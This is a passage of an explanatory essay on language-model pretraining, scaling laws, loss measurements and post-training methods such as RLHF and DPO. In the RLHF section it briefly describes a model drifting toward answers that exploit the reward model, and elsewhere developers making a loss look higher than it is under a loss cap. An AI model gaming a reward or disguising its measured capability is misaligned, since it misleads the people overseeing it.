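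Bender and Koller accepted that a translation system trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them if it matched a supervised one. They would then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. But if every success shows only that the task never needed meaning, no performance could count against the theory, and the dispute is partly about how to use the word "understand". Their point about reference is stronger. A model that has only processed text cannot pick out a coconut in a photograph, and they would expect training on images as well to help with that. This is a real limit on text-only models, but a much narrower one than being unable to give useful advice about coconuts.

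### Predicting well for the wrong reasons

A model might also predict well by using shortcuts that fail on other data. Bender and Koller cite BERT, which scored remarkably well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When Niven and Kao added versions of the items with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer gave away the answers, BERT's score dropped to chance.

More recent experiments have tested whether a model that predicts sequences learns the rules behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the planets' positions written as tokens. It predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact). The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula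 that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. One formula they recovered was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which leaves out the distance. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different, nonsensical formula, while a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

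They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves picked a legal next move about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The model had recovered as much of the board as it needed for prediction, and its training did little to reward recovering more.

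The planet example is less damaging than it looks because the simulated planets did not pull on one another. Each one followed an ellipse, which a model could extend without representing force. Kepler predicted orbits in much this way decades before Newton explained them.

Part of the failure also came from the design of the model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The model therefore started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and training never fully made up for this. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers as input instead and added noise to the training examples to keep errors from building up. Their transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it developed internal representations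 of the forces. So prediction can lead to the deeper law, but here it took a restriction that the researchers chose because they already knew that Newton's law works from moment to moment. Researchers can't supply such a hint for every subject in web text.

Detkov and Thomson (2026) got closer to language in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*. They first built artificial worlds of 1,024 places joined by moves, and held back 5 per cent of the moves for testing. Each held-back move could be inferred from the remaining moves and a rule. For example, if "left" leads from place 2 to place 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. Models that saw every place along a path learned the moves they were shown but did no better than chance on the held-back ones. When they hid the places in between, so that a model had to combine moves internally, accuracy on the held-back moves averaged 96 per cent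 for three kinds of rule. Neither method worked for rules about moves that repeat in a cycle. Longer inferences were also harder. With two-move paths, a transformer correctly predicted 95 per cent of the moves that followed directly from its training data, but only 49 per cent of those that required working out another missing move first. Training on four-move paths raised the 49 per cent to 95 per cent.

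They then fine-tuned base language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" were about 1 per cent accurate on facts they had to infer. With "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", accuracy rose to 73 per cent for facts about grandparents and 45 per cent for inferring predecessors from successors or the reverse. Both versions used ordinary next-token prediction, so that objective alone cannot explain the failure. The difference came from how much the text left the model to infer. The grandparent figure is somewhat inflated, because "parent's parent" comes close to stating the answer; in the artificial worlds, removing this kind of help cut accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent. Models trained on either wording still failed to infer "Dana is Ines's child" from "Ines is Dana's parent".

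These models were small and trained on narrow data. They show that low loss doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a rule it can apply elsewhere, but they don't establish a limit on what prediction can teach. It is hard to see how surface shortcuts could produce the new mathematics that OpenAI reports. However, prediction does not fully explain that result either. The same post notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

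### What a base model lacks in conversation

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on a prompt from their octopus thought experiment, a plea for help from someone who has a few sticks and is being chased by a bear. The model continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" This is useless as advice but plausible as the next line of an adventure story. A base model continues a prompt, and the continuation may not answer the person who typed it.

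A language model can fail at a task it is able to do because the prompt does not make the task clear. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3, given the first sentence of a news story, often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. When they put three complete articles in the prompt, it wrote short news stories that readers could tell from real ones only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In a test that requires the last word of a passage, most of GPT-2's mistakes were words that could plausibly continue the sentence but not end it. Fill-in-the-blank examples made it clear to GPT-3 that the final word was required, and raised its score on the same test from 76 to 86 per cent.

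A question on its own gives the model far less guidance. The next line could be another question, as in the moon-landing example. On a forum it might be a joke or a complaint that someone has asked this before, and on a help page it would be an answer. A base model assigns some probability to each of these. It also may not stop after answering. Once it has written "vin blanc" in the prompt above, the most likely continuation is a new line with another English phrase to translate. And because it learned to predict what people write, it can assign a higher probability to a popular mistake than to the correct answer.

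## Why developers came to rely on unlabelled data

Developers use nearly all their training text to make a base model, even though a base model is poorly suited to conversation. Their reasons rest on five claims. Labels are slow and expensive to make. Unlabelled text is plentiful. Every token of text gives a training signal, while a label carries only a few bits. The loss falls predictably as developers add computing power and text. A lower loss improves many abilities at once. All five claims were broadly right when developers made the change, but each has since needed some qualification.

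### What labels cost

The question-answering system described earlier used 100,000 questions from a dataset called *SQuAD*. To create them, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers $9 an hour and asked them to spend four minutes on each paragraph. At that rate, the 23,215 paragraphs would take about 1,550 hours and cost about $14,000, or 13 cents a question. Labels that require legal experts cost far more. For *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had such experts mark important clauses in contracts, and valued the work behind some 13,000 labels at over $2 million, or about $150 each.

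The speed of human annotators limits labelling more than money does. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, found that experienced annotators could correct the grammatical analysis of about 750 words an hour. At that pace, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would take 7.5 million working years. Nobody would want grammatical labels on that much text, but any label that requires a person to read the text would also take too long. Reading it once, at 250 words a minute, would take 375,000 working years.

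Pretraining is also expensive. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, enough to pay for more than 4,000 datasets like SQuAD. The saving comes from using one pretrained model for many tasks, including ones that nobody had in mind during training. It also depends on who would otherwise do the labelling. Howard and Ruder's pretrained classifier needed a tenth as many labels as one trained from scratch. The same reduction would save about $12,500 on a dataset like SQuAD and $1.8 million on one like CUAD. Models now write many labels themselves, which weakens the cost argument, although for some questions no available judge can supply a reliable label at any price.

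### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are usable for training (90 per cent confidence interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). GPT-3 trained on about a thousandth of the central estimate. By 2025, Alibaba was training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and three more doublings would use nearly the whole estimated stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This could happen sooner if developers train small models on far more text than is efficient, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

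Developers can stretch the supply by going through the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how quickly repetition loses its value. If *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* the number of repeats after the first pass, their fitted formula is approximately:

effective tokens = *U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/15.4))]

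With four passes (*R* = 3), a trillion tokens are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh ones, so little is lost. With 40 passes they are worth about 15 trillion, and no number of passes can bring them above 16.4 trillion. The largest of these models had only about 9 billion parameters, and the limit probably depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) repeated a corpus of 200 million tokens, penalised large weights much more strongly than usual and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that this could match a standard method given about five times as much text. Multiplying the 300 trillion tokens by such factors would count some repetition twice, because Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for it.

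Developers can also stretch the supply of text with synthetic data, meaning text written by models. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared repeating text with rewriting it, using an early version of its model and a test of short factual questions. Ten passes through the original text gave an accuracy of 23.8 per cent. Ten passes through a single rewritten version gave 27.4 per cent, and one pass through each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9 per cent. Rewriting therefore beat plain repetition, although the rewritten articles were meant to contain only the facts in the originals. It helps a model absorb what people have already written down but does not add to it.

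Training on synthetic text can also degrade a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the text degenerated into nonsense. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed that this collapse depends largely on discarding the old data. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new batch of data replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value if the batches accumulate alongside the original data. Developers have no reason to delete their human text, so collapse is a weaker objection to synthetic data than it first appeared.

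Choosing text better has probably mattered more than finding more of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer collections, which came from broader scrapes of the web and better filtering, cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. Improvements to the models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were small, each using less than a fifty-thousandth of the computing power of a large 2022 training run, and the scores came from fairly easy tests. Still, the results suggest that the number of available tokens is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them.

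### Bits per example

In a 2016 talk, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that unsupervised learning provides more information than supervised or reinforcement learning. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. By his rough estimate, a learner gets millions of bits per example from predicting missing parts of its input, 10 to 10,000 bits from predicting human labels, and occasionally a few bits from rewards.

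A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the sentence "She drank the tea", the model's probabilities for the four words were 0.25, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.5, so the words carried 2, 4, 1 and 1 bits, or 8 in total. A label marking the sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical carries 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. LeCun's figure of millions of bits was for video, and a sentence carries far fewer. The 25,000 labels that Dai and Le used for film reviews hold about 3 kilobytes, while fifteen trillion tokens at only 1 bit each hold nearly 2 terabytes.

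But many of those bits are useless. Four of the 8 bits above come from the choice of "drank", and a model that learns to expect "drank" instead of "sipped" has learned little about anything else. A label carries few bits, but they concern exactly the distinction the developer cares about. In Dai and Le's experiment on short film reviews, predicting the words of the reviews supplied far more training targets than the labels did, yet made the classifier slightly worse. Reinforcement learning is an even better counterexample, because reasoning models have improved a great deal from verdicts of right or wrong, each of which gives at most 1 bit for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. LeCun's comparison is roughly right about how much signal each method supplies, but it is little help in judging how useful each bit is.

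### Predictable loss

Pretraining is a large bet, and developers want to know what they will get before they pay for it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training text and the computing power grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla law after the large model they built to test their findings:

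loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because people do not write predictably. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The other letters are constants.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) doubted the published constants. The original team had probably done fewer than 500 training runs, but its error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The table applies both versions of the formula to Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

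| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.0835 | 0.0815 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.1632 | 0.0752 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.937** | **1.974** |
| Reduction from doubling the parameters | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
| Reduction from doubling the text | 0.0288 | 0.0168 |

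The two predicted losses differ by only 2 per cent, but they lead to different advice. Doubling the parameters takes about as much computing power as doubling the text. Doubling the text is clearly the better use of that power under the original constants, but the two are about equally good under the re-fitted ones. The re-fitted result agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' own recommendation, based partly on other methods, to increase both at the same rate.

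The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the information in text a model could ever learn to predict. In the re-fitted version, 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is irreducible, so 92 per cent of what Chinchilla failed to predict is noise to any model of this kind. The remaining 8 per cent is still a large amount of information over trillions of tokens.

The forecasts have worked well for developers who kept their method fixed. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss on its internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecasts have been less reliable as a guide to what to build. For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making a model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both about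 3.2 times. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about the same computing power as the company's earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times the text. It scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Developers following the first law had therefore spent two years building models that were too large for the text they trained on.

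The formula gives diminishing returns. Each doubling of the text removes a fixed fraction of a term that is already small, so it lowers the loss by less than the doubling before. Whether another doubling is worth paying for depends on how much a slightly lower loss improves the model's abilities.

### OpenAI's loss record

Some of the best evidence on that question comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements in November 2026 of how well its base models predict a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematics problems had about 0.76. These figures cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which is much higher partly because ordinary prose is less predictable than code.

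Pachocki links each of these small drops in loss to abilities that nobody had trained for separately. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 raises a model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) from 37 to 47 per cent. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came when the loss fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

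The chart was also relevant to a two-year argument over whether pretraining was plateauing. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that all three leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's Orion was reportedly a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. GPT-4.5 also disappointed many people when it came out the following February, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this added to doubts about scaling inside the companies. Some of those doubts now look mistaken. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the new chart as evidence that pretraining kept improving while attention was on reinforcement learning.

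That is clearly true of 2026, but it is a generous description of the years before.

### Abilities that grew while the loss stood still

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in the newsletter thezvi that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. This suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

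Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values the loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

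| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models, though 10 points above GPT-4o. Claude models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

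Broader measures show the same timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, midway through the period when OpenAI's loss was flat. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not targeted with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cannot tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because developers also began letting models reason at length before answering.

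Pretraining may have improved in those years in ways that a chart of loss against time cannot show. A developer who learns to train more efficiently can either lower the loss or reach the same loss with a smaller model. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives an economic reason for choosing the smaller model. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for its largest model of the time and $15 for a medium-sized one, and Google's medium-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro already performed about as well as Google's previous top model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show such gains in efficiency.

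In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the progress due to pretraining from the progress due to post-training. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of that pace (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) did not depend on predicting text better. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. But a roughly even split fits the evidence better than the view that either pretraining or post-training accounted for nearly all the progress.

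### Can the measurements be trusted?

The chart's losses may not be comparable across models, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *thezvi* mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer split a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 had an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer split the file into 900 tokens, a model that predicted it equally well would have the same total but an average of 1.01. An uncorrected change like this could hide progress after GPT-4, but it could not explain the sharp fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

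Dividing the total by the file's length in bytes would remove the problem. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this for future comparisons between companies. Microsoft did not need to do this for its MAI-2 model because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. thezvi gives the result as 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different doubt, that newer models may do well on OpenAI's code because developers now train them on more code, rather than because they are better at prediction in general. Ivanov found some evidence against this by measuring loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all published after the models' training data ended. Losses on all three rose and fell together, and the main result changed little whichever one was used. Ivanov could not run the same check on OpenAI's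 models, and OpenAI concedes that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

A model's loss also may not reflect its ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be as capable as any other model. This matters mainly if developers agree to keep their models' loss above a set level, because some might then look for more practical ways to make the loss appear high.

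### The 2026 acceleration

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's chart for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of models released since GPT-3.5. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year, and the second, which begins in February 2026, falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. At the later rate, it would take less than five months.

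The first line makes the early years look steadier than they were. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the line falls in three years, and then barely changed until the models of 2026. The second line covers less than a year of releases.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI automating the work, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) goes further and argues that METR should have treated catching up as the default explanation. By this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026,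 code-named Spud, in similar terms.

This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require a new law of progress. Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer adds computing power or text to a fixed method, whereas here the method, the computing power and probably the text all changed together. If the fall came mainly from OpenAI working through a backlog of research, it should slow once the backlog is used up, but it may not slow if AI systems are increasingly finding the improvements themselves.

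## Human examples and preferences in conversational models

A base model needs relatively little human labelling to become an assistant. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. By comparison, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Developers now use far more data at this stage, but the steps are easiest to follow in this early version.

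### Instruction tuning

The first step is instruction tuning. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tried this with existing research datasets in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote more than 60 datasets as plain-language instructions and fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on them. The fine-tuning made the model better at following instructions for types of task that were not in its fine-tuning data. The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets of these unseen types.

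Classification and question answering, the staples of research datasets, made up only about 18 per cent of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had contractors write full answers to prompts that customers had submitted, along with some that the contractors made up. GPT-3 did slightly better on customers' requests when fine-tuned on these 13,000 examples than when fine-tuned on about a million of FLAN's. The test favoured the contractors' data, which came from the same source, but the match between examples and use clearly mattered more than the number of examples.

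Loss on held-out demonstrations is a poor guide to answer quality at this stage, because a good answer can be worded differently from the one a contractor wrote. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model was already getting worse at predicting held-out ones, yet labellers rated it higher after further passes.

### Turning rankings into a reward

People can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this by training a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. OpenAI asked its labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36, and the full set of prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million.

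The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model whose last layer OpenAI had replaced so that it produced a single number, *r*, for each answer. Its loss for one comparison was:

loss = −ln σ(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the rejected answer), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The σ term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. GPT-3 replied that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, then listed some likely ones, including the destruction of the pumpkin. If a labeller prefers InstructGPT's answer, and the reward model scores it 1.5 and GPT-3's answer 0.5 (invented numbers), the difference is 1, so the probability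 is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. A gradient step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other in proportion to 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so the reward model changes more when its ranking is wrong.

Only differences between scores affect this loss, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The reward model also learns whatever the labellers were rewarding. OpenAI had told them to value humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged in its answer about pumpkins. Two labellers made the same choice about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70 per cent of the time.

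### Staying close to the starting point

In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 customer prompts for which OpenAI had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring ones more probable. If nothing held the language model back, it could drift towards strange answers that happened to score well, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones people ranked. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

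objective = *r* − β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

The starting probability comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable loses 2.3β. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the penalty also preserves variety, since the model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer. They give the distribution that maximises the objective:

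new probability ∝ starting probability × *e*^(*r*/β)

Suppose a model initially gives a curt answer, with a reward of 0, 90 per cent of the time and a fuller answer, with a reward of 1, 10 per cent of the time. The fuller answer's share rises to 23 per cent if β is 1, to 86 per cent if β is 0.25, and to more than 99.9 per cent if β is 0.1. Because the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero.

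Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some other tasks, including translation from French and answering questions about a passage. Mixing in next-token prediction on pretraining text reversed much of this decline and worked better than a stronger penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula above so that β × ln(new probability / starting probability) serves as the reward. This leaves out a constant, which is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels out when they are compared. Developers can then put this reward into the pairwise loss and train the language model on it directly. At the start, the two rewards are equal and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, then with β = 0.1 the difference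 in reward is 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. DPO did at least as well as PPO in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It still needs the human comparisons, and it keeps the penalty in another form, because the loss always compares the model with its starting point.

### Why labellers preferred the smaller model

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

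This does not mean that the small model knew more, since GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. The large InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96 per cent of its fine-tuning data was in English. It must have learned nearly all its French in pretraining, and fine-tuning on mostly English instructions was enough to make it follow instructions in French.

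The whole procedure is semi-supervised because it combines a huge amount of unlabelled text with a small number of human labels. For the largest model, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 2 per cent as much computing power as pretraining. The reward model extends the human labels to answers that no person has judged, much as self-training extends labels to unlabelled examples. Taken separately, instruction tuning and reward-model training are supervised, while the final step, reinforcement learning, is weakly supervised because it relies on the reward model's imperfect scores.

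### Does this stage only teach style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If this "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is right, a few good examples should be enough for the later training. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from a research dataset.

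Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Bard's in 58 per cent, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. The GPT-4 figure counts ties in LIMA's favour, and people preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57 per cent of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, but adding more examples alone did little. The test prompts were mostly open-ended, so style strongly influenced the ratings.

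Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked more directly at what tuning changes. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the details of its size were mostly the base model's first choices too. The two models also agreed more as an answer went on.

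At every position in this test, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, which helped it a great deal. If each token had a 77.7 per cent chance of agreement, independent of the others, the base model working alone would reproduce the first 20 tokens of an answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Different wording is not necessarily worse, but a few tokens can greatly change an answer. Starting with "sorry" can turn it into a refusal, and a single wrong digit makes a calculation wrong.

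Lin and colleagues also tested base models without changing their weights. They put a general instruction and three carefully styled examples in the prompt, and reported that the best of these models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that this method still fell short of instruction tuning on an established conversation test, especially with stronger base models. More and better examples in the prompt narrowed the gap.

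### The evidence from harder tasks

Tasks with a correct answer test the hypothesis more strictly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked school maths problems. They tested both on new maths problems and had GPT-4o choose the better answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Problems solved | Comparisons won |
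|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 maths examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This is a serious problem for the case built on LIMA, which rests largely on such comparisons, though mostly with human judges. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 maths examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added thousands more.

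Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on how good a result the few examples are supposed to produce. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the required result explicit by looking for the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program's length includes any examples, prompts or changed weights it contains, but not the model itself. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) got the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent on the same kind of school maths. None of the three base models they tested had scored above 29.6 per cent without help. No program they tried got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 above 1.1 per cent when it had random weights instead of pretrained ones.

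So a very small addition can bring out a lot of a base model's ability, but the team found limits to this. Their best maths score with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4 per cent before its developers' post-training and 82.8 per cent after it. Either post-training had taught the model something, or a better program exists that the researchers did not find. SmolLM3's post-training had included practice problems from the same maths dataset.

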